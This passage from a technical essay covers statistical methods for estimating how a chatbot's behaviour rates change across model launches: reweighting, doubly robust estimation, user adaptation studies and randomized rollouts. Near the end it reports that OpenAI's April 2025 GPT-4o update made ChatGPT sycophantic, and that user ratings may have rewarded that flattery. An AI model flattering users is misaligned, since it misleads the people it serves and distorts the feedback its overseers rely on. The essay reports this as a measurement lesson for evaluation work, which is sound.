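An input missing from either period gets a share of zero. To imitate S, the developer weights each old conversation by the probability that a conversation like it is new, and each new conversation by the probability that a conversation like it is old, with both probabilities calculated as if the two samples were the same size. No weight exceeds 1 before rescaling, so a few conversations are less likely to dominate. Correcting for unequal sample sizes is essential here because the correction can change the reweighted rate, whereas with ordinary density-ratio weights it multiplies every weight by the same constant, which cancels out.

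The total change then splits into three terms:

- **Old mix to shared mix, old system:** R(M₀, S) − R(M₀, P₀)
- **Old system to new system, shared mix:** R(M₁, S) − R(M₀, S)
- **Shared mix to new mix, new system:** R(M₁, P₁) − R(M₁, S)

In the two-category service, the shared mix is about 68% coding and 32% personal. The three terms are +0.59, −0.63 and +0.55 points, which add up to the 0.5-point rise, apart from rounding. The model effect of −0.63 lies between the −0.4 measured on the old mix and the −1.0 measured on the new one. If the service had added agent tasks, the third term would include them, and a new model's poor handling of those tasks would appear as a large input effect.

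Cai and colleagues developed the method for a prediction model that stays fixed while the world around it changes. Their middle term therefore measures a change in how recorded features relate to outcomes. For a chatbot, the outcome is whether the reply shows the behavior, so the middle term is the model effect. They tested the method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job:

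| Training data and where the model was used | Total accuracy lost | Old mix to shared mix | Changed relationship | Shared mix to new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, used in Maryland | 8.4 points | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 17.4 points | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | 7.5 points | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

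The method worked well in the two age experiments. It attributed almost all of the lost accuracy to changed inputs, and the last term was largest when the training data contained no older people.

In the West Virginia result, accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the method attributed about three quarters of the loss to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment. But the researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland, so a difference between the two populations appeared in the middle term. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In chatbot logs, if the description of requests omits an important feature, a change in that feature would likewise be mistaken for a model effect.

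### Which features of the requests matter

A developer can't tell from a large input effect alone which change in the requests caused it. New traffic may differ from old in topic, length, language and time of day, and most of these differences may not affect the behavior.

Feng and colleagues address this by dividing the data into groups by baseline variables, such as age and sex. For each group they estimate Δ, the change in a model's performance when all the other features shift from their old distribution to their new one. They then estimate Δₛ, the change when only a chosen set of features s shifts and the rest follow from it as they did before. The score for that set is

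1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

where E is the average over the new population. A score of 1 means that the chosen features account for the whole pattern of changes across groups. Each feature's importance is its Shapley value, calculated from these scores.

In the hospital example, accuracy fell from 70% on patients in general to 53% on heart-failure patients, mainly because the inputs changed. Nearly every feature had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages was little help. The scores singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

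The method also depends on which features influence which. In one simulation, only one feature shifted, but it affected a second. Feng and colleagues' method correctly gave more credit to the first feature, while three other methods gave more to the second. But their method covers only shifts in which the chosen features influence the rest, so its results could be misleading if the real influences are more complicated.

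A related score shows which features best explain a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. When a model that predicts public health insurance coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, its accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, mainly because this relationship differed between the states. Income best explained the difference. For a chatbot, the score could help find the kinds of request on which a new system behaves differently.

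### Combining weights with a prediction

A developer can also train a model m(x) to predict whether the new system will show the behavior on input x, then average its predictions over the old inputs. Doubly robust estimation combines this with weights:

average of m(x) over old inputs + average of w(x) · [y − m(x)] over new conversations

The second part uses the logged replies to correct the predictions. In the two-category service, the right answer is 1.6%. Suppose the prediction for personal requests is 5% instead of 4%, and the weights are 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1.6 and 0.4.

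| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% | 1.80% | +0.20 points |
| Weights only | 0.50 × 1.5 × 1% + 0.50 × 0.5 × 4% | 1.75% | +0.15 points |
| Both | 1.80% + 0.50 × 0.5 × (4% − 5%) | 1.55% | −0.05 points |

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) explains that this is because the error, apart from sampling noise, is the average of the weight error multiplied by the prediction error. If either is zero everywhere, only sampling noise remains, and if both are small, their product is smaller still. This assumes that the developer fits the weights and predictions on different conversations from those used in the final average, usually by dividing the data into parts and rotating them. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, 90% confidence intervals from this kind of estimator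 came close to including the true value 90% of the time as the samples grew, while intervals based on predictions alone did not.

The combination also reduces noise if the predictions explain much of the variation in the labels, as *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) points out for a related estimator. They are unlikely to do so for a very rare behavior, because if m(x) is close to zero for every request, subtracting it from the label changes almost nothing. Doubly robust estimation also can't fix a lack of overlap, because there are no logged replies to correct the predictions for the missing kinds of request.

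### Weighting replies instead of requests

All the weights so far change the mix of requests. Another method keeps the requests and weights the logged replies to estimate how a different model would have behaved. Each reply's weight is the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's, so a reply that the new model is twice as likely to write counts twice. In principle this estimates R(M₁, P₀) without generating any text, provided the old model could have written anything the new one might write.

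The method breaks down for long replies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight of a reply is the product of a ratio for every token. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, a small difference between the models. The average squared ratio is 1.01, so each token reduces the effective sample size by about 1%. Starting with a million replies, the effective sample size is roughly:

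| Tokens per reply | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 100 | 370,000 |
| 500 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

Researchers who train models on older replies face the same problem. *VESPO* (2026) describes the variance of these weights as growing exponentially with the length of the reply. Weighting each token by its own ratio is less noisy, but *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that it gives biased results because it ignores how likely the earlier part of the reply was.

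Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reply weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used five combinations of model and prompt, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The raw weights left an effective sample size below 1% of the data. Smoothing the weights raised it to more than 80%, but the estimates still identified the better of two systems only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing. Grading new replies from each system identified the better one 94% of the time. Doubly robust estimation did no better than grading new replies, because its weighted part added only noise.

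Smoothing failed because it can't add the missing replies. Only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were of a kind that the other systems would typically write. The probabilities were also unreliable. For a copy of the original system, every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26%. Outside researchers may not have the probabilities, since *OTROPE* (2026) notes that many commercial programming interfaces do not provide them.

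Reply weighting is more practical when the system chooses from a short list of options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies it to the choice of tool and conversational style rather than to the full text of the reply. A developer could do the same for a behavior such as calling a tool unnecessarily, but not for one that depends on exactly what the reply says.

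### When one category hides different requests

Standardization assumes that within each category, any remaining differences between old and new users do not affect the behavior. In one respect, this assumption is easier to satisfy for chatbots than for employment data, because a chatbot can respond only to what it receives. A user's age or mood matters only through the messages, files, stored memories and settings. If x contained all of these, users who sent the same x would have the same chance of getting the behavior, but a category or embedding leaves out much of x.

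Coarse categories can make the model appear to have changed when it hasn't, as the earlier split of personal requests into practical and emotional ones showed. With only two categories, coding and personal, reweighting the new model's traffic to the old mix gives a rate of 1.6%. With all three categories, the weights are 1.6 for coding, 0.24 for practical and 1.2 for emotional requests, and the reweighted rate is 2.0%, the same as the old model's.

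Unrecorded user traits can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose the model does not change and shows the behavior on 14% of personal requests from people in distress and 4% of other personal requests. If the share of personal requests that come from people in distress rises from 20% to 40%, the rate for the category rises from 6% to 8%. Weighting the new traffic to the old mix then gives 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 8% = 2.4%, compared with 2.0% before, so the model appears to have become worse even though it has not changed.

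Changes in how the developer assigns categories can be just as misleading. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reweighting to estimate the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When less active customers became more common, reweighting had an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. But when a simulated fault recorded zero activity for half the customers, reweighting corrected for a change in customers that hadn't happened, and its error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. A revised topic classifier could cause the same error in chatbot logs, so the developer should relabel both periods with the same version of the classifier.

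The easiest problem to overlook is that reweighting can hide a model's effect when the topic classifier reads the model's reply. Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 requests, and the old model answers 100 of them in an emotional tone while the new model answers 300 that way. With both models, the behavior occurs in 10% of emotional exchanges and 1% of the rest, so the overall rate rises from 1.9% to 3.7%. The new model caused the entire rise, because the requests were the same. But if the classifier labels exchanges by tone, the share of emotional conversations appears to grow from 10% to 30% of traffic. Weighting them back to 10% lowers the new model's rate to 1.9%, which removes the increase it caused.

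The developer should therefore assign categories based on what the system received before it replied. For a single reply, that includes the earlier conversation, which the model helped to write. For whole conversations, the opening message is a safer basis, though it is a weaker guide to how the conversation developed.

A developer can look for these errors by comparing two periods in which the system stayed the same. After reweighting, the rates for the two periods should agree apart from chance. If they don't, the categories are missing something that affects the behavior. Passing this check is encouraging but not conclusive, because a launch may attract people who differ from existing users in ways that don't show up in ordinary weeks. If the new model still runs, the developer can also have it answer a few thousand old requests and compare the rate of the behavior in those answers with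 the reweighted rate.

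## Users who adapt to the model

Fixed prompts, re-querying and reweighting all keep the inputs constant while the model changes. In live use, people stop sending requests that the old model always got wrong, try ones that the new model can now handle, and change their wording once they see what works. When the new model causes such changes (user adaptation), there may be no single answer to whether the model or the users changed the statistics. For example, if a warmer chatbot leads more people to talk about their private lives, and such talk elicits more flattery, the added flattery comes from a change in users' messages that the model caused.

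### Direct and total effects

Two different quantities could both be called the effect of a new model. The direct effect is the change in the behavior rate when the developer swaps the model and keeps the inputs as they were. The total effect is the change when the developer swaps the model and lets users respond. Write P(M) for the inputs that the public would send at a given time if system M were in service. Then

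direct effect = R(M₁, P(M₀)) − R(M₀, P(M₀))

total effect = R(M₁, P(M₁)) − R(M₀, P(M₀))

The difference between them, R(M₁, P(M₁)) − R(M₁, P(M₀)), is the effect of adaptation.

The change in the rate from before the launch to after it includes the effect of changes in inputs that would have happened anyway, so it differs from the total effect. To calculate the total effect, the developer would need to know what people would be sending now if the old model had stayed, and the logs don't contain that if everyone has moved to the new model.

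In the two-category service, personal requests grew from 20% to 50% of traffic and the overall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.5%. The effect of the launch depends on how far personal requests would have grown without it:

| Personal share if the old model had stayed | Outside changes | Direct effect | Adaptation | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −0.4 points | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| 30% | +0.5 points | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
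| 50% | +1.5 points | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

All three rows fit the same logs. In the first, the launch caused the whole rise, even though the new model is no worse on any kind of request. In the last, the rate would have reached 3.5% without the launch. The direct effect is an improvement in every row, but we can't tell from the logs whether the total effect was to raise or lower the rate.

Replaying a frozen set of inputs and re-querying both estimate the direct effect for the inputs the developer collected. A re-queried rate therefore predicts the live rate well only if adaptation and outside changes are small or cancel out. Reweighting the new traffic to the old mix is also meant to estimate the direct effect, but it removes only the adaptation that shows up in the recorded categories. The raw before-and-after change combines the total effect with any change that would have happened without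 the new model. To separate the two, the developer has to keep some users on the old model, ideally chosen at random.

The total effect depends on when the developer measures it, since users in the first week after a launch have had little time to adapt.

### Ten attempts at the same picture

An experiment with image generators measured both effects. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) asked people to reproduce a picture by describing it to a model. In December 2023 they randomly gave each participant DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts, and participants did not know which they had. Each got one of 15 target pictures and 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, with a bonus for the best fifth. The analysis covers the first ten prompts from each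 of 1,893 people.

The score measured how similar the generated image was to the target according to CLIP, a neural network that represents images as lists of numbers. Identical images score 1. The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

People with DALL-E 3 and no rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the models were assigned at random, this difference estimates the total effect without outside changes. The DALL-E 3 group also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap widened with each attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the prompts in both groups, so the extra words don't seem to have been padding.

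Several weeks later, Jahani and colleagues put each group's prompts to the other group's model. They also reran the prompts on their original model, so that an unannounced update in the meantime could not distort the comparison. These are the four cells, relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
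| DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

The direct effect is 0.0084, or 51% of the total. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to prompting, and so report a roughly equal split. But the p-value for the prompting effect is 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015, so prompting could account for very little of the gain or for most of it.

The equal split also depends on changing the model first. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave DALL-E 2 a gain of only 0.0020, which is well within the range of chance. If the prompts change first, they account for 12% of the total gain and the model for 88%. About three quarters of the prompting effect is therefore an interaction between prompts and model, because the more detailed prompts helped mainly when the model could follow them.

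In the third group, GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, often by adding details that participants hadn't asked for. Such a rewriter is part of the deployed system, M, even though its output looks like user input. A developer that logs only the rewritten prompts can't replay them fairly through a system with a different rewriter, and may mistake a change in the rewriter for a change in its users.

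### Longer prompts that made little difference

Jahani and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with a more open task. 1,857 people each designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. Because the logos had no target to match, a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared them in pairs and picked the one that better satisfied the brief. The researchers converted nearly 21 million of these judgments into a quality score for each logo.

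DALL-E 3 again did better than DALL-E 2, by more than half a standard deviation, and its users again wrote prompts about 25% longer. But running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 93% of the gain. The change in prompts accounted for the other 7%, and its effect could have been zero.

Judging by the length of their prompts, people had adapted about as much as in the first experiment, but this had almost no effect on the score. The score is open to question, because human judges often disagreed about which logo was better. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a change in users' prompts after a launch as evidence that a behavior rate changed as a result. To check that, the developer has to run the prompts from before and after the launch on the same model and compare the rates.

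### When a better model makes people try less

Adaptation can also work against the direct effect. Jahani and colleagues illustrate their reasoning with a formula for the quality of a result:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort that the user puts into the prompt. Each unit of effort costs k, and the user chooses x to make Q − kx as large as possible. The best choice is

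x = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

For a user with s = 1 and k = 0.01, doubling the model's capacity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the best effort from 7.8 to 4.6 units. If effort stayed at 7.8 units, quality would rise from 0.98 to 0.9996. Because the user eases off, it rises only to 0.99. The direct effect is +0.0196 and the effect of adaptation is -0.0096, so the user gives up about half of the possible improvement to save work.

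In this formula, a more capable model leads to more effort only when effort is burdensome (when θs is less than about 2.7 times k). Jahani and colleagues assume that the burden is small, which implies that people with DALL-E 3 would try less. But those people wrote longer prompts, which suggests they tried harder. The formula is only meant as an illustration, and the bonus may have kept participants working when ordinary users would have stopped.

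Users who adapt to a new model could also change a behavior rate. For example, people might stop adding "don't guess if you aren't sure" to factual questions because the new model seems reliable. If that instruction had been preventing some fabricated answers, part of the new model's improvement would disappear in live use. A replay set drawn from the old traffic would still contain the instruction, so it would overstate the improvement.

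### From Midjourney V3 to V4

Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, studied Midjourney users who chose what images to make. The image generator ran on a public chat channel, where Lin could see both the prompts and the resulting images. The sample was 500 people who each submitted at least 50 prompts to every version from V3 to V6. Because the same people used every version, changes in their prompts can't come from a change in who was using the service. The sample leaves out newcomers and people who soon gave up.

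V4, released in November 2022, followed prompts much more closely than V3. The average prompt grew by about 3.3 words, from 19.6. Users wrote "realistic" and "detailed" less often, apparently because V4 produced realistic, detailed images without those words. They used more words for colors and photographic techniques, which V4 handled better, and more often wrote ordinary sentences instead of strings of keywords.

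To measure how much of the change in images came from the prompts and how much from the model, Lin took the final prompts from 1,000 V3 sessions and 1,000 V4 sessions. A session is a series of closely related prompts from one person. Lin ran the V3 prompts on V4 and the V4 prompts on V3, then matched each V3 prompt with a similar V4 prompt. GPT-4o described every image, and another model converted the descriptions into embeddings.

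Write F(model, prompt) for the embedding of an image. The whole shift for a matched pair is D = F(V4, new prompt) − F(V3, old prompt). The model's share of it is

[F(V4, old prompt) − F(V3, old prompt)] · D / (D · D)

where the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. This measures how far swapping the model alone moves the image along the line from the old result to the new one. The prompts' share uses F(V3, new prompt) in place of F(V4, old prompt). On average, the prompts account for 73% of the shift and the model for 20%, leaving 7% for both together.

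The 73% probably overstates adaptation. The closest match for a V3 prompt is a different prompt from a different session, so a prompt for a robot in a city might be paired with one for a robot in a forest. The method counts that difference as a change in prompts, even if the upgrade didn't cause it. If Lin had paired V3 prompts with other V3 prompts, the prompts would have accounted for the entire shift without any adaptation. That comparison would show how large a shift to expect from ordinary variety. Users' interests may also have changed for reasons unrelated to V4, and no users were randomly chosen to stay on V3 for comparison.

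Lin also points out that both shares were positive in 96.5% of pairs, and interprets this as evidence that better models and adapted prompts reinforce each other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both shares use the same image, F(V3, old prompt), as their baseline. If that image is unusual by chance, the others will all differ from it in much the same direction, and both shares will be positive. If the four images differed only by chance, each share would be about 50%.

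### Why the percentages differ so much

Dividing the results of all three tasks in the same way makes them easier to compare:

| | Reproducing a picture | Designing a logo | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Closeness to a target | Judged quality | Direction of change in content |
| Who chose the subject | Researchers | Researchers | Users |
| Model alone | 51% | 93% | 20% |
| Prompts alone | 12% | About 0% | 73% |
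| Both together | 37% | About 7% | 7% |

The outcome measures explain much of the difference. A closeness score reflects only changes that bring the image nearer to the target, and a quality score reflects only changes that make the logo better or worse. Lin's measure counts every change in content. For example, asking for a castle instead of a cat changes the content completely, even if both images are equally good.

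The freedom to choose a subject matters too. Midjourney's users could change both what they made and how they described it, while Jahani and colleagues' participants could change only how they described an assigned picture or logo. An open-ended task isn't enough to produce a figure like Lin's. The logo task was open-ended, though its briefs fixed the subject, and prompting mattered even less there than in reproducing a picture.

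A behavior rate is a single score, like closeness to a target, but users choose what to ask, as they do on Midjourney. None of the percentages in the table can replace a measurement of the behavior in question. Both studies also concern image generators already in use by 2023, and Jahani and colleagues name text generation and programming among the areas that need further research.

### Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

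Chat logs contain evidence that users of text models change their phrasing when they change models. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed only the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. They separated what people asked for from how they asked. In "Please write a Python program", for instance, the program is the request and "please" is phrasing.

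Long-term users kept making new kinds of requests at a steady pace, but within about five conversations the average user had settled on two to four ways of phrasing them and seldom added another. If this holds for other services, then between launches a chatbot's existing users will change what they ask more than how they ask it.

Phrasing continued to differ between users. The average distance between two users' phrasing was about 0.156, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's successive conversations. An influx of new users could therefore change the phrasing in a service's traffic more than practice changes the phrasing of existing users.

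WildChat offered GPT-3.5 from the start and added GPT-4 in October 2023. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had more than three conversations with each model. For each person, they compared the phrasing of the last few GPT-3.5 conversations, up to five, with one another and with the first few GPT-4 conversations. Distances among the GPT-3.5 conversations clustered near zero, while distances between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, similar to those of new users. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a new model can lead users to start exploring again.

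Phrasing differed after the switch, but GPT-4 did not necessarily cause the difference. These users chose to switch, and some may have had a new kind of task in mind. Phrasing depends on the task, most of all when people seek emotional support. The conversations on either side of the switch were also further apart in time than those within the GPT-3.5 group, so a slow drift in phrasing would produce some of the same pattern. The researchers could get a baseline by dividing the conversations of people who stayed with GPT-3.5 at a similar point and making the same comparison.

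A large distance across the switch also doesn't prove that users were exploring. Someone who adopted one new style on the first day with GPT-4 and never varied it would have a large distance too. The variation among the GPT-4 conversations would be a better test, because it should start high and then fall if people begin exploring again.

If users change their phrasing mostly at launches, testing a reweighting method on ordinary months may not show whether it works at a launch. A developer might find that the adjusted rates agree across two ordinary months, then apply the same categories to a launch, when phrasing changes more.

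### Logged messages that no longer fit

People also adapt from one message to the next. Lin estimates that Midjourney users would need 313% more prompts to reach the same final prompt if they couldn't react to the images along the way. This estimate depends on the assumptions of a statistical model of how people search for a good landscape prompt, but it illustrates how strongly later prompts can depend on earlier results.

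In re-querying, the log is a reliable source of user messages only up to the new model's first reply. Suppose a user asks for a household budget, the old model leaves out the rent, and the user's next message is "You left out the rent." If the new model included the rent, that message no longer makes sense. The new model might apologize for a mistake it didn't make, and a grader might flag the apology as dishonest. The flag would count against the new model, even though this exchange could hardly happen in live use.

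A new model can also change the number and kind of follow-up messages users send. Suppose that 100 people each bring one task. The old model fails on 40 of the tasks, and each failure leads to one complaint. Both models show a behavior in 1% of first replies and 5% of replies to complaints. With the old model, the expected number of cases is 1 + 2 = 3 in 140 replies, a rate of 2.1%. If the new model fails on only 20 tasks, the expected number is 1 + 1 = 2 in 120 replies, or 1.7%. The rate falls because there are fewer complaints to answer. The direct effect is zero, and re-querying with the old model's inputs would correctly show no difference between the models. However, the resulting rate of 2.1% would be too high as a forecast of the new model's live rate.

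### Replies inherited from the old model

Cutting the conversation just before the new model's first reply avoids later user messages that don't fit that reply, but the remaining text still contains the old model's earlier replies. The new model may copy their style, or it may have to continue a situation it would never have created, such as a half-written romantic story.

An example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that every conversation has ten replies and that flattery tends to continue once it has begun. The old model has a 1% chance of flattering the user in any reply if it hasn't yet done so in that conversation, and a 20% chance if it has. The new model reduces the first figure to 0.5% and leaves the second at 20%. The average rates over all ten replies are:

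| Who writes the new reply | Who wrote the earlier replies | Rate of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | 1.83% |
| New model | Old model | 1.35% |
| New model | New model | 0.93% |

Re-querying gives the middle figure, which shows an improvement of about 0.5 points, while the improvement in live use would be 0.9. It understates the improvement because the new model is continuing conversations that already contain the old model's flattery, which the new model would have been less likely to start. If the order of the models were reversed, re-querying would miss nearly half of the deterioration. Changes in user behavior don't contribute to this error, because the example assumes that users write the same messages whatever the model replies.

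The simplest check is to compare the two models on opening messages alone, where there are no inherited replies. In the example, the rates are 1% and 0.5%, which is the true difference in how readily the models begin to flatter. The developer can then repeat the comparison on second replies, third replies and later ones. If the difference shrinks as conversations get longer, inherited replies may be the reason, though long conversations also tend to cover different topics from short ones.

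Inherited replies may cause little error for most of the behaviors that Williams and colleagues track, especially when a GPT-5 model replaces a similar one. For GPT-5.4, changed prefixes, which include new kinds of request as well as inherited replies, caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. A small error from inherited replies would explain why simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

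Other explanations are less reassuring. Environment mismatch could have masked any benefit from simulating later turns. The simulated turns may also have introduced as much error as they removed. Averaging over many behaviors could also hide an improvement for the few that build up over a long conversation, which seem likely to include emotional reliance.

Replies inherited from an earlier model should matter more when the two models are further apart. OpenAI points out, in discussing tests on WildChat, that a model's behavior always depends on the context. In those tests, GPT-5 models continue conversations begun by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Most of those conversations are short, which limits how much the newer models inherit. A developer who replays long conversations across a similar gap can't rely on that limit.

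### Letting another model play the user

Simulating more than one reply requires something to write the user's next message. This is usually a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a certain goal. Commercial tools already offer this. Databricks' *Conversation simulation* describes an experimental feature that generates multi-turn conversations from test scenarios and lets developers run the same scenarios on each version of an agent.

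A test with simulated users fixes each user's goal but lets their messages vary with the model's replies. If the simulated users are realistic, the test estimates the direct effect plus the adaptation that happens within a conversation. In the household budget example, a simulated user would complain about the missing rent only if the rent was missing. But the test leaves out changes in who uses the service, what they come for and whether they return. In the two-category service, a simulation with the old mix of goals would miss the growth in personal requests, even if each simulated user was realistic.

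A whole conversation is harder to simulate realistically than a single message. If each simulated message has a 5% chance of being something no real user would write, a conversation with ten simulated messages has only a 60% chance of containing none. A simulated user that is too polite may never push back against a wrong answer, so the test would miss a model that gives in when users push back. One that is too agreeable may encourage flattery that would irritate real users.

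A developer can measure some of this error by having the old model and simulated users continue logged conversations from their opening messages, then comparing the results with the real continuations. The two sets should agree on behavior rates, number of messages, message length and how often users object. This is the same kind of check as running GPT-5.2 on its own prefixes, except that it tests the simulated user. If the two sets differ, comparing the old and new models with the same simulated users may cancel some of the difference.

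Passing that check would show that the simulated users respond realistically to the old model, but the developer needs to know how people will respond to the new one. A more demanding test would repeat Jahani and colleagues' experiment with simulated participants. They would try to reproduce the same pictures, some with DALL-E 2 and some with DALL-E 3, without any indication of which model they had. If they adapted as people do, the DALL-E 3 group would write prompts about 24% longer than the DALL-E 2 group, and those longer prompts would improve DALL-E 3's results much more than DALL-E 2's.

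## Randomized rollouts and following the same users

In a randomized rollout, the developer gives the new model to a randomly chosen group of users, leaves the others on the old one, and grades a sample of both groups' replies from the same days. The difference between the two groups' rates of a behavior estimates the model's total effect on those users. Web companies call such comparisons A/B tests, and the DALL-E experiment was a small one.

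Both groups have to be measured at the same time because traffic can change within days. In Anthropic's June Economic Index, personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Suppose a model shows a behavior on 4% of personal requests and 1% of others. If personal requests grow from 35% to 50% of the total, the overall rate rises from 2.05% to 2.5%. A developer who compared the Thursday before a launch with the Saturday after it could wrongly attribute that increase to the new model, whereas a randomized rollout compares both groups over the same days.

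### Replacing one part of a running system

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, explain the logic of such tests using the system that places ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They describe the system as equations, each giving one quantity as a function of its direct causes. A user's intention leads to a query, the query and the advertisers' bids determine the ads, and the ads and the intention determine the clicks. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. For a chatbot, switching to a new model replaces the equation that gives the reply as a function of the message.

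What a user sees on one page also affects what they want next. Measuring a model change with this feedback in place gives the total effect, and blocking the feedback gives the direct effect.

In ordinary logs, whatever leads a user to choose a model may also affect the behavior being measured. For example, people who pick the newest model may also bring the hardest problems. Bottou and colleagues argue that randomization is the only correct solution, because a random draw is independent of every other cause, including those nobody has thought of. Reweighting can balance only the features that the developer has recorded.

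The result also depends on what the developer randomizes. Bottou and colleagues wanted to know how different score thresholds for prominent ads would affect clicks and revenue before users or advertisers reacted, so they randomized individual page views regardless of the user. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks. One person could see pages with different thresholds, so slow changes in habits affected the results for all thresholds alike. Similarly, a chatbot developer who randomizes each new conversation measures the direct effect plus any adaptation within the conversation. To capture slower adaptation, the developer has to keep each person on one model.

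### What a one-week test misses

In the two-category service, suppose the new model caused all of the growth in personal requests, so the direct effect is −0.4 points and the eventual effect of adaptation is +0.9. If adaptation follows an exponential curve, the part that has appeared after t days is

0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/30))

where 30 days is an assumed time scale. The difference between the groups then changes sign:

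| Days on the new model | Direct effect | Adaptation so far | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.4 points | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| 30 | −0.4 | +0.57 | +0.17 |
| 90 | −0.4 | +0.86 | +0.46 |

A developer who stopped after a week would conclude that the new model lowers the rate. To see the later rise, the developer has to keep a small group on the old model for months. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes a broader version at Facebook, a holdout group that gets none of the changes the company is testing. The company can use such a group to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period, but not to tell which of them was responsible.

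Even a long test mixes the direct effect of a change with users' adaptation to it. Google had this problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore ads (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). The learned change was usually much smaller than the immediate effect of showing different ads, and the immediate effect varied with the season and other updates. The researchers found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model.

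They solved the problem by giving both groups the same system at the end of the test. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned earlier. In the chatbot example, suppose everyone gets the new model after 90 days. The rate of the behavior is then 2.46% in the group that already had the new model and 1.60% in the group that has just switched. The difference of 0.86 percentage points is the effect of adaptation. If everyone got the old model instead, the difference would be 1.43 points, because the old model does worse on the extra personal requests. The developer has to measure quickly, since people who have just switched begin to adapt too. It should also use new conversations and account for stored memories, which may contain the earlier model's words.

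This method gives no result until the test ends. To follow learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues gave the new system each day to a new random sample of people who otherwise had the old one. They compared this sample with people who had used the new system all along. Both groups saw the same system that day and differed only in their past experience. Across ten changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. Partly because of such results, Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

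### The live tests of GPT-4o

Before releasing the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI tested it live with a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. These results and most of the laboratory tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

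None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Randomization makes a comparison fair for any outcome, but the developer still has to measure that outcome. The ratings may have hidden the problem, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor more agreeable replies. A model could have scored better because it flattered people more. If OpenAI had run a sycophancy grader on replies from both groups, the same test could have estimated the change in the rate of sycophancy.

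The length of the test may also have mattered. OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But a longer test using the same ratings would still not have measured sycophancy.

### People who leave, talk to each other or arrive later

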